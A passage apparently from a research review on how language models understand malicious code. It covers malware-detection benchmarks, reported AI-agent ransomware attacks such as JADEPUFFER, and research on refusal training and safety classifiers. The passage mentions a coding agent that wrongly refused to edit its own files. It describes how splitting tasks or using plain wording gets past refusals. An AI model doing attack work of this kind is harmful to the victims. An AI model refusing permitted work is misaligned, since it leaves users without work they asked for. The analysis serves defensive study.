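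The experiments therefore suggest that what a model learns from flawed code depends partly on whether the preceding text gives a reason to expect the flaw, and that the text's meaning matters to some extent as well as its wording. This falls short of showing that the model grasps intent. A better test of purpose would use the same encryption routine in two sets of training requests, one asking for it to protect backups and the other openly asking for it to extort money. Both sets give a reason to expect encryption, so the code should be about equally surprising in each. If only the extortion requests made the model broadly misaligned, it would be hard to deny that the purpose had an effect of its own.

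### Saying what unfamiliar malicious code is for

Security teams often have the opposite problem, with a program in hand and nobody to say what it is for. Ryan and colleagues tested how well 13 models could help. In the first task, the models had to say whether a Python package was malicious. The researchers scored them with F₁, which combines precision P, the share of flagged packages that really are malicious, with recall R, the share of malicious packages that the model flags:

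F₁ = 2PR / (P + R)

The models' average scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.99. Most of them caught most of the malicious packages, but they often flagged harmless ones too. Each model saw files from 10 malicious and 93 harmless packages, so a model that caught all 10 malicious packages and scored 0.40 would have wrongly flagged about 30 harmless ones.

False alarms would be a bigger problem outside the test, because malicious packages are rarer there. Suppose a model catches every malicious package and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. With ten harmless packages for each malicious one, roughly the ratio in the test, 67% of its alarms would be correct. Ryan and colleagues estimate that the ratio for PyPI as a whole is 73 to 1, at which only 22% of the alarms would be correct.

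In the second task, every package was malicious, and the models had to identify what made it so from a list of 47 specific signs in seven broad categories. They scored 0.69 for identifying the categories and 0.48 for the specific signs, and they also reported signs that weren't there. They were good at identifying signs that take the form of a recognizable piece of code, but tended to miss those that depend on the surrounding program or its author's intent.

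One package in the collection has 75 lines, only one of which sends information about the user's folders to the attacker. Many honest programs also send data over the internet, and a backup tool may send everything on the disk. The line in this package counts as theft because it sends the data without the user's knowledge or consent. A model can tell from the line alone that it sends data, but it needs context from outside the line to judge whether that is theft.

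Larger models were not noticeably better at finding the signs. The open models in the test had between 4 billion and 120 billion parameters. Code complexity was the only one of the five factors Ryan and colleagues examined that had a meaningful association with the scores. The one proprietary model was GPT-4.1, from April 2025, so the strongest current models may do better. The researchers recommend using models to pick out suspicious packages for people to check, but not to explain what a malicious package does.

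*MalCVE* (2025) reports a much better result for a tool that converts Java programs back into readable code, has a model summarize them and uses the summaries to detect malware. The tool averaged 97% accuracy on 3,839 programs. This is consistent with the lower scores, because deciding that a program is malicious is easier than saying what it does and why. A model can also reach the right verdict for poor reasons. *Is "Knowing It's Malicious" Enough?* (2025) reports that seven widely used models relied more on surface cues than on evidence an analyst could verify, and had trouble connecting facts from different parts of a program into an account of the whole attack.

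In *CyberSOCEval*, a set of tests for models that assist security teams, Deason, Bali and colleagues (2025) gave models a record of what malware did instead of its code. They ran samples of five kinds of malware, including ransomware, on an isolated Windows machine and logged details such as the running processes and the files the malware produced. The models then answered 609 multiple-choice questions about the logs. Another model drafted the questions, and security experts checked each one. The models answered between 23% and 34% of the questions correctly, compared with 0.63% for random guessing.

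Those scores look worse than they are, partly because a question could have several correct options and an answer counted only if the model picked all of them and nothing else. A model that judges each of ten options correctly 90% of the time will get the whole question right only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Some questions may also have depended on general security knowledge, since one of the sample questions asks which precaution would best prevent an attack. A wrong answer therefore doesn't always mean the model misread what the malware was doing.

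Models that reason at length before answering did not do much better than other models, although they do in mathematics and programming. Deason and colleagues suspect that these models lack training in security analysis. If so, following the steps in a log is less of a problem than recognizing what people use those steps for, which a model can't deduce from the log. The study did not include GPT-5 or Claude 4, which came out after the research was finished.

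### Misleading names and comments

Attackers choose the names in their own programs, and sometimes they exploit a name that people already trust. In March 2026, according to Ryan and colleagues, attackers put code that stole passwords and access keys into litellm, a genuine and popular Python package. The name and reputation fit the original package but gave a false idea of what the new code was for.

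The direct way to measure this effect would be to change the names in one malicious program from accurate to misleading to meaningless, and see whether a model's description of the program changes. Ryan and colleagues varied the models' prompts and settings but not the code. Spiess and colleagues did change the names, which slightly lowered most models' accuracy, but they used harmless functions and asked only what each would output. A model can in principle work out the output without any names. Identifying a program's purpose should depend more on names, because the instructions alone often don't reveal it.

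Tests on decompiled code give some indirect evidence of whether models can tell what code is for. Turning source code into a Windows program normally discards the comments and many of the names, and decompiling the program doesn't recover them. Chawla and Prasad (2026), in *A Decompilation-Driven Framework for Malware Detection with Large Language Models*, had models classify such code as harmless or malicious. Standard models showed promise but weren't reliable enough to replace antivirus software. A model fine-tuned on examples of both kinds did much better, but its performance dropped noticeably on newer malware.

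We would expect a model that had learned the habits of particular malware authors to do worse on newer malware. But a drop isn't conclusive evidence of this, because newer malware may also do things that a competent analyst would find unfamiliar. Recovered code is also awkward to read for reasons other than its missing names.

Renaming a ransomware program "nightly backup" and changing nothing else would easily show whether a model relies on names or traces the encryption key through the code. The first kind of model would start calling the program a backup tool, while the second would detect that the owner of the files never gets the key.

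## Ransomware written or run by language models: what worked and what failed

Tracing the key through a program is also useful for examining real cases. In 2026, security companies described two ransomware programs that apparently left nobody able to unlock the victim's data. A language model probably wrote one and may have helped write the other.

### JADEPUFFER and the 31-second repair

JADEPUFFER is Sysdig's name for the operator behind the attack that Clark reported on 1 July 2026. The attack started on a server running Langflow, a tool for building applications around language models. The agent got in through a known flaw, searched the server for passwords, and moved to its real target, a second server that held a company's databases and the settings for its software services. Sysdig counted more than 600 pieces of code that the agent sent in a short time.

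At one point the agent created an administrator account for itself and then failed to log in. Computers normally store a scrambled form of a password, called a hash. Clark thinks the step that should have produced the hash may have returned nothing, so that the agent saved a blank. Twelve seconds after the failure, the agent tried a default password and prepared a simpler one of its own. Nineteen seconds after that, it sent 15 lines of code that produced the hash by a different method, deleted the broken account and created it again. The next login worked.

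The new code also printed the version number of the library that makes the hash. That would be little help in diagnosing a problem with the password alone, so the agent seems to have been looking for the fault in the right place.

The agent made other repairs at a similar pace. When a storage service replied in a different format from the one the agent had requested, its next program read the new format. When the database software refused a deletion because other data depended on it, the agent's next attempt got round the restriction. Clark argues that this repair required understanding why the deletion had failed. That may be too strong, because programmers have posted this error and its usual fix online many times, and a model could match one to the other without working out the cause. Together, though, the repairs are decent evidence that the agent could follow what its code was doing,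 at least when a failure produced information it could use.

All of this comes from one company, Sysdig. The Decoder's *JADEPUFFER is the first agentic ransomware operation* pointed out in July that the victim, the police and other security firms had not confirmed the account, and that Sysdig sells products for detecting such attacks. The best evidence that a language model was involved comes from a trap that Clark described on a Microsoft podcast in August. His team planted paragraphs that revealed the location of a resource, sometimes encoded or in a rare language. An ordinary attack script couldn't have extracted the location, because a reader had to piece it together from the sentences, but the attacker went straight to the resource. So something was reading the text and acting on its meaning, though this doesn't show whether it understood extortion.

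### A ransom demand that could not work

The agent encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and their history, and left a note that demanded Bitcoin and gave an email address. Two minutes later it replaced the note with one that stated the exact number of records. It had generated a random encryption key, which its code printed once. According to Clark, the agent never stored or sent the key, so the victim could not have recovered the records even by paying.

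In the note, the agent wrote that it had encrypted customer data as well, but the encryption code that Clark published affects only the configuration records. The agent then deleted whole databases. It justified this in a code comment by saying that their contents were already backed up on another server, but Clark found no evidence of a backup. If there wasn't one, a saved key would have restored the configuration records but not the deleted databases.

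The comment about the backup gives the reason a competent extortionist would give, since data is worth a ransom only if someone still has a copy. But the model could write this without checking that the backup existed, much as other models explained a rhyme scheme correctly and then wrote lines that didn't rhyme. The operator may, however, have told the agent that there was a backup.

The payment address is an example from Bitcoin's developer documentation, so it appears often in the text that models train on. It is also a real address that has received about 46 bitcoins. Clark says the model may have reproduced it from its training data, in which case the money would have gone to a stranger who collects whatever arrives there, or the operator may have owned the address and supplied it. He can't tell which, because he hasn't seen the agent's instructions. The first explanation seems more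 likely, because it would be a big coincidence for the operator to own such a well-known address.

### Why the key went missing

One explanation is that the model did not understand how extortion works and assembled something that looked like it. The missing key and the borrowed address fit this explanation well, because both would be normal in example code. Short encryption demonstrations often generate a key and print it for the reader to see, and documentation needs a sample address.

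Each failure that the agent repaired had produced an error or an unusable result. Despite the lost key, the code ran to the end without an error, the records were unreadable, and the note was in place. Only an attempt to restore the data would have exposed the mistake, and nobody carrying out the attack had a reason to try. This fits the idea that much of the agent's competence came from the machine's feedback.

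The code Clark published includes a comment, beside the line that prints the key, noting that the key is never stored or sent. The comment reads like an analyst's annotation, but Clark doesn't say who wrote it. If the agent wrote it, the model had identified that the key would be lost and continued anyway, which would be a very different failure from overlooking the problem.

Sceptics blame the operator. *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026) quotes Aaron Walton of the security company Expel, who thinks the operator was an amateur. This person let a model encrypt a system without making sure that it stored the keys, and didn't provide their own payment address. Walton also objects that many second-hand reports used the name JADEPUFFER for the model, when Sysdig had given it to the operator.

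Clark agrees that a person was heavily involved. He told CyberScoop that someone had set up the servers behind the attack and chosen the victim. According to HSToday's *The ‘First’ AI-Run Ransomware Attack Still Needed a Human to Begin*, a person also supplied the password for the victim's database, which they had obtained in an earlier break-in. "End to end" therefore describes the technical work, not the planning.

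Walton is right about who is responsible, but the operator's carelessness only explains why nobody caught the mistake, not why the model made it. A skilled criminal hired to hold a database to ransom wouldn't need to be told to keep the key. But if the operator asked only for encryption and a note, the model did what it was asked. The operator might also not care whether victims get anything back, since a victim who doesn't know that the key is gone may still pay. An expert quoted in Assured Intelligence (2026) takes the opposite view, that the model lost the key incidentally and no person designed the attack that way. Neither view can be confirmed without the operator's instructions.

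It's also possible that the operator has the key. If JADEPUFFER's agent fed the output of its commands back to the model, as Codex does, printing the key would have put it in the agent's session, and perhaps in a log on the operator's computer. Several details suggest that the agent received this output. It reacted to error messages, displayed stolen credentials by printing them, and somehow obtained the number of records for its second note. Clark is certain that the key can't be recovered, but he doesn't explain why the agent would have received other printed output but not this line.

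Even so, a line in a long log is a poor record to rely on for returning someone's data, because an extortionist with several victims has to know which key belongs to whom. CyberScoop also reports that Sysdig found signs that more than one model was used, so the model that wrote the ransom note may never have had access to the key.

These explanations can all be partly true. The model may have copied the habits of example code, the operator may not have checked it, and the key may still be in a log that nobody has searched. The case is good evidence that an agent can carry out a ransomware attack without securing the key that gives victims a reason to pay, but weaker evidence that the model couldn't have explained why the key mattered if asked.

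### The second campaign

JADEPUFFER soon attacked again through the same Langflow server, this time with a better tool, a compiled program called ENCFORGE (Clark, 2026, *JADEPUFFER evolves*). ENCFORGE looks for about 180 file types, including those in which companies keep trained AI models, and its ransom note gives the same contact address as before.

This time the ransomware handled the keys correctly. ENCFORGE follows the usual public-key design, with only the public key built into the program. Its error messages refer to a separate tool for making key pairs. The ransom note tells victims to send an email and wait for payment instructions, so it contains no payment address that could be wrong.

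If a model wrote both programs, it handled the key badly in one and well in the other, perhaps because the requests differed. But nobody outside the operation knows who wrote ENCFORGE. On the podcast, Clark said it was very hard to tell whether AI had built a compiled program like this. He thought the operator had probably used AI, but only because most people now would. His colleague Crystal Morin mentioned another possibility, that a technically skilled person builds the program and gives it to a model to use.

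The operator could also have learned from Sysdig's first report that the key was missing. Clark says the campaigns were only days apart. ENCFORGE has many options and code for both Windows and Linux. That is a lot to build in that time, although a model would speed up the work, so someone may have started on it before the first attack.

The agent's own contribution was a series of scripts to get ENCFORGE running on the host machine after it failed to download the program. Each new script corrected a fault in an earlier one, and the agent reached a working version in 5 minutes and 24 seconds. The final script did a trial run, started the encryption and counted the encrypted files. The private key was held elsewhere, so the agent couldn't check whether the files could be restored. An agent therefore doesn't need to know how the keys work if the tool is well designed, but it wouldn't notice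 a design flaw that made the files unrecoverable.

Morin said on the podcast that the same Bitcoin wallet in both ransom notes linked the attacks, but Clark's written report links them by email address, and the note he reproduces contains no wallet. It's a small slip, and the email address still connects the two campaigns, but both accounts come from researchers at one company, who are the only source.

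### Sicarii's discarded private key

In December 2025, the ransomware operation Sicarii began advertising for affiliates, criminals who carry out attacks with a program that someone else supplies. Researchers at the security company Halcyon found that Sicarii's program makes a new pair of keys every time it runs, encrypts files with them and then discards the private key. According to Computer Weekly's *Broken decryptor leaves Sicarii ransomware victims adrift*, the researchers advised victims not to pay, because the attackers couldn't unlock the files either.

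The program contains most of the right parts, but it makes the key pair on the victim's machine, as an ordinary demonstration of public-key encryption would, instead of carrying a public key that the attackers made beforehand. Whoever wrote it knew that ransomware uses two keys but seems to have missed why the private key has to stay with the attackers.

Halcyon assessed "with moderate confidence" that the developers may have used AI tools, and that these could have contributed to the error. Both claims are only possibilities, and Check Point Research's *Sicarii Ransomware* (2026) adds little support for them. The operator told Check Point's researchers that AI tools had helped to build the group's website, but that isn't evidence that they were used to write the encryption program.

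Check Point also found many signs of inexperience. Someone used a single account to upload most of the known Sicarii samples and a source file with a misspelled name to a public malware-scanning site. The operator openly asked for ransomware in group chats. The program tries to create an account on Amazon's cloud service without checking whether the machine has Amazon's software. A beginner could lose a private key without using a model.

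People made mistakes with keys long before models could write code. Anyone could find the AIDS Trojan's key, and in 2015 a programming error in a version of the Power Worm ransomware destroyed its victims' keys. A lost key is evidence of AI only if models lose keys more often than inexperienced people do, and neither Halcyon nor Check Point compares the two.

Sicarii may have had aims beyond extortion. Its program also installs a component that damages the victim's system, and Check Point suspects that the group's conspicuous Israeli identity is an act. Check Point's researchers nevertheless described the program as credible ransomware. It encrypts each file with its own random key, so anyone who checked only for encryption would have concluded that it worked.

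### Slopoly's description of itself

Slopoly, the backdoor that IBM's researchers found in early 2026, did not fully match its description, but its code worked. It reported to the attackers' server every 30 seconds, checked for new commands every 50 seconds, and kept the attackers' access open for more than a week.

The description in Slopoly's comments is accurate except for the word "polymorphic". The program takes commands from a control server and is there to maintain access, but it can't alter its own code. IBM's researchers suggest that a separate program may produce copies of Slopoly with different names and settings, but they regard this as standard practice for malware. The code also includes an unused function called "Jitter", which was presumably meant to vary the timing of its messages.

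The model may have written the comments to match the request instead of the code, so the errors in them don't necessarily show that it was confused about what the program does. If the user asked for polymorphic malware, the model may have repeated the word "polymorphic" from the request and then failed to write code that fit it. The variable names may also reflect the request. IBM's researchers take them to show that the model intended a malicious design and that any safeguards had failed. The names do suggest that the text the model was working from included a malicious purpose, but the user could have put it there, or even chosen the names.

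IBM is the only source for Slopoly. Its researchers could not identify the model that wrote it, but guessed from the quality of the code that it was a less advanced one. Slopoly had no encryption key to lose, because the ransomware in that attack was a separate program, Interlock. Interlock is well established, and its developers handle keys properly.

### What a prototype measured

Investigators of real attacks rarely see what the attacker told the model, whereas academics can control it. In August 2025, the security company ESET announced that it had discovered PromptLock, a program that had a language model write its malicious code as it ran. SecurityWeek later reported that PromptLock was a prototype from New York University.

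Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025), in *Ransomware 3.0*, tested the prototype on a personal computer, a company server and an industrial controller. For each machine they prepared ten sets of 200 to 500 files, with ten sensitive files in every set. They used two open models, gpt-oss-20b and the larger gpt-oss-120b. The surrounding program gave the model one task at a time, and for coding tasks it then had the model check the results and suggest corrections. The table shows success rates for some of the tasks, in per cent.

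| Task | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| List the files | 100 | 100 |
| Read the contents of sensitive files | 10–40 | 90–100 |
| Choose a form of attack | 100 | 100 |
| Encrypt files on the company server | 90 | 80 |
| Write the ransom note | 100 | 100 |

The larger model's low scores in the second row come mainly from refusals. In one run on the company server, it refused to write code that would display the contents of private files, then wrote the code that encrypted nine of them. Raz and colleagues phrased each task as an ordinary request and never showed the model the whole plan, so the encryption task looked like normal programming.

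Success in the fourth row means only that the code ran and encrypted files, not that it implemented the cipher correctly. When Raz and colleagues compared the code with the official definition of the cipher, the larger model's code was always correct. The smaller model's code was correct in only one of the eight runs counted as successes. In the other seven it had small errors, such as reversing the order of some bytes. An attacker could adapt the decryption program to undo most errors of this kind, but Raz and colleagues warn that a few might make the data unrecoverable. Even the larger model was working from an outline of the cipher, which both models had in their instructions.

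The models could not have repeated JADEPUFFER's mistakes. The researchers told them that the key would come from outside, and the researchers' own program encrypted it with the attacker's public key. The researchers also supplied the payment address where a note needed one. So the experiment shows that a model can write the encryption and the threats, but not whether it would keep the key without being prompted.

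The models' choices offer a little evidence about whether they understood the purpose of an attack. Given a list of three attacks, they chose to steal files from the personal computer, encrypt them on the company server and destroy them on the industrial controller. The only exception was one run in which the smaller model chose both theft and encryption for the server. These were sensible ways to hurt each victim, although the list made choosing them easier.

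The models were worse at picking out the files that mattered. They found 78% to 83% of the sensitive files on the personal computer, but only 38% to 48% on the controller. A list of family passwords is obviously private from its name, whereas a controller's important files are often settings it needs to run. Raz and colleagues attribute the gap to unfamiliarity. A model that worked out how losing each file would affect the owner should have done better, but the models had only the file names at that stage, and a person might have struggled too.

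### People who rely on a model, and models that rely on people

Anthropic's threat intelligence report of August 2025 describes a criminal who used the company's model, Claude, to develop several versions of a ransomware program and sold them on internet forums for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic judged that the seller could not have written or repaired essential parts of the program, including the encryption, without the model.

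If that is right, the seller understood what the ransomware was for, and the model supplied the knowledge of how to build it. Anthropic could judge this better than the investigators in the other cases because it could see how the seller had used Claude. But it was describing misuse of its own product, and outsiders can't check the conversations. The sales are poor evidence that the ransomware fully worked, because a buyer who tests it on a few files may not find out until much later whether they can be restored.

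A person and a model seem to have shared the work in an attack on a group of British schools in September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate Compromise* reports that the attackers reached 50 machines and encrypted 37. They were affiliates of 3AM, a ransomware group whose encryption program has existed since at least February 2023.

The evidence that a model was involved is mostly the timing. *3AM Hits European Schools*, Baciu's November 2026 report for the security company Bitdefender, examines nine occasions on which the attacker retried a failed step. The delay was always between 40 and 101 seconds, whether the new attempt changed one detail or replaced the whole command. A person would normally need longer to rewrite a whole command. Moving on to a new task took minutes. Baciu concludes that the pattern fits a person choosing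 each step and a model handling the retries.

The attacker also contacted the schools' backup software in a way that didn't match its documentation, which Baciu considers typical of a model writing from memory. People make such mistakes too, so the timing is stronger evidence.

Bitdefender had no access to the attacker's own computer, so Baciu can't identify the model or rule out that a person was copying commands and results back and forth by hand. That person would have seen every result, and might have understood all of them or none. Bitdefender is the only source for this case as well. According to ITPro's *Cyber researchers issue warning over 'hybrid AI' ransomware capabilities*, Bitdefender expects more attacks like it in 2027.

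### Who has to know what the key is for

A ransom scheme can work as a business only if someone has at some point understood how the key works, but that person need not take part in the attack. ITPro reports that 3AM's core group develops the encryption program and leases it to affiliates, who share the proceeds. An affiliate can extort money from a school without knowing what a private key is, because the core group worked out the encryption years earlier. People could therefore use ransomware without understanding it before language models were involved, and an agent running ENCFORGE is in much the same position.

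Where the understanding lay differs from case to case, and sometimes between parts of the same attack. In the 3AM attack and the New York prototype, people had designed how the key was handled. The seller Anthropic described knew what the code was for but apparently lacked the skill to write it. In JADEPUFFER's first attack, the operator presumably wanted money and the model could repair code, but neither made sure that the victim could recover the data by paying. ZeroFox's *JADEPUFFER and the Arrival of Agentic Ransomware Threats* predicts that, for now, agents will often produce extortion demands with this flaw.

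None of these cases clearly shows a model arranging, without being told, for the attacker to keep the key. The seller Anthropic described comes closest, since someone who couldn't write the encryption probably didn't design the key handling either, but the seller may have told the model how to handle the key. The cases also don't show that models can't do it. Investigators learn only about attacks that somebody noticed, often because the code was clumsy or full of comments. IBM's researchers expect AI-written malware to be much harder to recognize once it has been compiled, and ransomware in which a model handled the key perfectly might look like any other.

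## How refusal training acts on a model that can already write the code

The larger model in the New York prototype could probably have written the code it refused to write. Refusal training generally comes after a model has learned to program, and it changes when the model uses that ability but does not remove the ability.

*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 pairs of models before and after post-training, the stage that includes refusal training. A linear probe could already tell harmful requests from harmless ones before post-training, and it did not systematically do better afterwards. Post-training changed how strongly a harmful request raised the scores of words that open a refusal. In all 18 pairs, the parts of the model that process each token separately (the MLPs) contributed more to raising these scores after post-training. The median share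 of their positive contribution that came from the last quarter of the model's layers rose from 23% to 64%. So post-training seems mainly to have linked the models' existing information about harmfulness to the words of a refusal.

Models sometimes decline requests before any refusal training, as the LessWrong post *base llms refuse too* points out. One commenter there attributes this partly to ChatGPT text in the training data. A model whose training data contains many refusals can produce one as a likely continuation.

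### Teaching a model to decline

The simplest form of refusal training is fine-tuning on requests paired with written refusals. It uses the same penalty as next-token prediction, −log p, usually applied only to the answer's tokens. The penalty doesn't measure harm, and a model that refused everything would do well on these examples. Developers therefore mix in harmless requests paired with helpful answers. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the aim as getting the model to decline selectively.

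Preference training uses comparisons instead of model answers. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes the usual three stages. Developers first fine-tune the model on examples. People then compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which one they prefer. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the first model so that its answers score higher. The usual penalty for the reward model is

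−log σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here r₁ is the score of the preferred answer and r₂ the score of the other one. If a refusal scores two points more than a working program, the reward model predicts an 88% probability that people will prefer the refusal. People should prefer the refusal when the request is to lock a stranger's files, and the program when the files are the user's own. Training on both kinds of request could teach the model to take ownership into account. But if the harmful requests in the training data nearly always contain words like "ransomware" or "victim", the model can get the same reward by reacting to those words.

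Some developers train models on the reasons for safety decisions as well as the decisions. *PurpCode* (2025) describes a method modelled on OpenAI's "deliberative alignment", which teaches a model written safety rules and how to apply them. The PurpCode model first learns from examples of reasoning that cite the relevant rules, after automatic checks have removed examples that lead to bad answers. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for being both safe and useful. In one example, a user wants to load a settings file, and the reasoning explains why one loading function is safer than another. This example concerns an accidental flaw rather than a malicious program.

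### Classifiers outside the model

Companies can also screen a model's inputs and outputs with separate classifiers. One checks the request, another checks the answer before it reaches the user, and the surrounding software blocks whatever they flag. These classifiers have their own parameters and training, and a company can replace them without changing the main model. So when a chat service declines to provide a program, the model behind it might not have refused. Both refusal training and classifiers sometimes fail.

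A classifier may be a language model. Llama Guard 3, for example, has eight billion parameters and labels requests as safe or unsafe. Using a small classifier that takes the main model's hidden states as input requires less compute. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports F₁ scores of 83% to 99% on three test datasets for such classifiers, which have less than 0.2% as many parameters as the main model. They are still separate programs, but they rely on information that the main model has computed.

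That information may be cruder than the scores suggest, because a probe may separate harmful requests from harmless ones only by the words that usually accompany harm. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that classifiers trained on hidden states mostly learned instruction patterns and trigger words. They flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. They also did much worse on data unlike their training examples.

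### Harmfulness at one token, refusal at another

A well-trained model normally refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, which makes harmfulness and refusal hard to tell apart. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) therefore examined harmful requests that a model had answered and harmless ones that it had refused, using three open chat models with seven or eight billion parameters.

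In a chat model's input, a few fixed tokens follow the user's request to mark where it ends and the answer begins. The researchers compared the hidden state at the last token of the request with the hidden state at the last fixed token, just before the answer. Both hidden states can contain information from the entire request.

At each position, they averaged the hidden states for harmful requests that the model had refused, giving R, and for harmless requests that it had answered, giving A. They then scored the hidden state h of each exceptional request:

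s = cos(h, R) − cos(h, A)

Here cos is cosine similarity. A positive score means the request is closer to the refused harmful requests, and a negative score means it is closer to the answered harmless ones. The exceptions' scores changed sign between the two positions.

| Request | At the last token of the request | Just before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but answered | Closer to refused harmful requests | Closer to answered harmless requests |
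| Harmless, but refused | Closer to answered harmless requests | Closer to refused harmful requests |

The hidden states at the end of the request therefore group mainly by whether the request is harmful, while those just before the answer group mainly by whether the model is about to refuse or comply. These patterns are averages, and individual requests varied. In Llama 2, the second pattern appeared only in the later layers.

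The models refused some harmless requests, including a question about how to "sever" one's employment with a company. The hidden states for such questions fell with those for harmless requests despite the wording, which seems to contradict *False Sense of Security*. But the harmless requests used to compute the average A appear to have included other questions with alarming words, which the models had answered. Including those would have helped to put the refused questions on the harmless side. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that a detector based on their method can fail on unfamiliar kinds of request.

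### The reply-inversion task

The grouping is only a correlation, so the researchers also changed the hidden states. Their harmfulness direction is the difference between the average hidden states at the end of harmful and harmless requests. Their refusal direction is the difference between the averages for refused and answered requests, taken just before the answer. Adding either direction to harmless requests could make a model refuse them. In Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction at its best layer produced refusals 94% of the time, and adding the refusal direction produced them 100% of the time. This test can't show whether the two directions do different things, because both lead to a refusal.

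The reply-inversion task separates recognising harm from refusing. The prompt describes a user's request and asks whether it could cause harm. The model must answer "Certainly", which normally opens a helpful answer, if the request could cause harm, and "No", which normally signals refusal, if it couldn't.

A model should answer "No" when asked whether a harmless request, such as how to kill the lights in a room, is harmful. Adding the harmfulness direction made the models answer "Certainly", so it had changed their judgement of the request. Adding the refusal direction generally left their answer at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction made the models answer "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

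This is good causal evidence that the two directions do different things, but it's less clear that the answers measure judgement alone, because subtracting the refusal direction from harmless requests also tended to produce agreeable words. The researchers present their work as an existence proof and say that the two kinds of information could be mixed in other ways.

They also found that the harmfulness direction depends on the kind of harm. The harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the corresponding refusal directions. The models therefore seem to hold more specific information about harm than refusal requires.

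Later work mostly supports the separation, with exceptions. *HARC* (2026) reports a similar structure in five model families, although the two directions diverge only in certain layers. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found the directions nearly unrelated in GPT-OSS, with a cosine similarity of 0.16. But refusal clearly depended on harmfulness in only two of the four models it examined. In a third, refusal responded to moral content more broadly, and the result for the fourth was unclear.

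Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) report results in *Behavior Beyond Text* that seem to conflict with this separation. They found cosine similarities of 0.69 to 0.86 between a direction for harmful requests and one for the decision to refuse. However, they measured both at the point where the model decides how to respond, which is where Zhao and colleagues had found that refusal dominates. Directions from two different tokens could also look unrelated partly because the tokens play different roles, so the reply-inversion results are better evidence of separation than the low similarities.

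If harmfulness and refusal are separate, a model can register that a request is harmful and comply anyway. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied three models that had lost nearly all their refusals of harmful cybersecurity requests. Probes could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, with an AUROC above 0.97 in the later layers. These probes were newly trained on the altered models, so they show that the information was still there, not that the original safety mechanism had survived. The paper's remedy acts on refusal during fine-tuning by keeping the start of the model's answers close to the original model's and training the model on complete refusals. This lowered the models' rate of compliance with harmful requests by an average of 72 percentage points.

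A model can also refuse a request that its hidden states group with harmless ones. So whether a model refuses to write ransomware doesn't establish whether it represented the request as harmful. The harmfulness direction isn't enough to show full harm recognition either, because none of these experiments kept a program the same and varied whether the owner of the files had consented.

### Alarming words and harmful results

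There are two common accounts of what refusal training teaches a model. One is that the model learns to react to surface cues, such as words and phrasings that often appeared in requests it was trained to refuse. The other is that it learns to judge what would happen if it answered. Both predict that the model will refuse harmful requests in alarming words and answer harmless ones in plain words, and most ordinary requests are one of these two kinds.

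The two accounts make different predictions when a request sounds more or less harmful than it is. The surface-cue account predicts that a model will refuse harmless requests that use alarming words and answer harmful requests that use plain ones. The judgement account predicts the opposite, provided the model has enough information to work out the harm. Both accounts can explain why models in the New York prototype wrote encryption code, since nothing in the task revealed the plan.

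In *Read the Scene, Not the Script*, Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models on requests that combined alarming or plain wording with harmful or harmless results. They wrote 150 groups of four requests. Each request had a background sentence that set the tone and a question that determined what the answer could be used for. They conclude that models have "consequence-blindness", because every model made mistakes when wording and consequences conflicted. They blame training that rewards the final decision without modelling its effects.

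The figures from Wu and colleagues suggest that "blindness" is too strong a word. All 12 models refused harmful requests in plain words more often than harmless requests in alarming words, whereas a model that reacted only to wording would do the opposite. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, refused about 83% of the harmful requests and 46% of the harmless ones, and QwQ 32B refused 35% and 9%. Wu and colleagues report the two kinds of error separately and don't make this comparison. It suggests that the content of the question affected these models more than the tone of the background. But it doesn't show that they reasoned about consequences, because they could have recognised a dangerous topic even in a neutrally worded question.

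Wu and colleagues also tested whether giving reasons in training makes a difference. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B on safe answers, either alone or with reasoning about consequences. After training on answers alone, the model fulfilled 7% of harmful requests, down from 76%, but it also answered only 42% of harmless requests that contained alarming words, down from 71%. The surface-cue account would predict this second drop. With reasoning about consequences, the model fulfilled 16% of the harmful requests and answered 68% of the harmless ones. In Qwen2.5 7B, though, the two kinds of training gave similar results, so the effect may depend on the model.

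Both accounts can also be true of the same model. Zhao and colleagues' results fit a model in which alarming words can trigger a refusal directly, while a separate assessment of harm also influences the answer. In that case, the model refused to explain how to "sever" one's employment because of the wording, even though it had also assessed the question as harmless.

Similar mistakes happen when models write code. *1GC-7RC* (2026), a test of AI agents on research tasks, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 occasionally mistook the agent's own files for untrusted code that needed a malware check and refused to edit them. Automatic reminders in the prompt may have caused the mistake, in which case the model refused because of text around the code rather than anything the code did.

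### From conversation to code

A model that learns to refuse in conversation has mostly practised replacing prose answers with prose refusals. Whether it also refuses to write a harmful program depends on what it learned. If it learned to judge the consequences of its answers, that judgement should carry over easily to code and, if anything, become stricter, because a program can do damage as soon as someone runs it.

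*Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) reports the opposite for 13 models specialised in coding. They refused nearly all requests to describe harmful software but were more willing to write the matching programs, by 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points depending on the model. The benchmark is unpublished, so others can't yet check these figures. If the figures are right, neither account explains the gap well, because a request to explain a keylogger (a program that records what someone types) and a request to write one contain the same alarming word, and writing one has worse consequences. Whether the answer is an explanation or code seems to matter in itself. *Code as a Weapon* (2026) suggests that refusing to write malicious code and refusing to explain it may depend on different mechanisms, but this is a conjecture.

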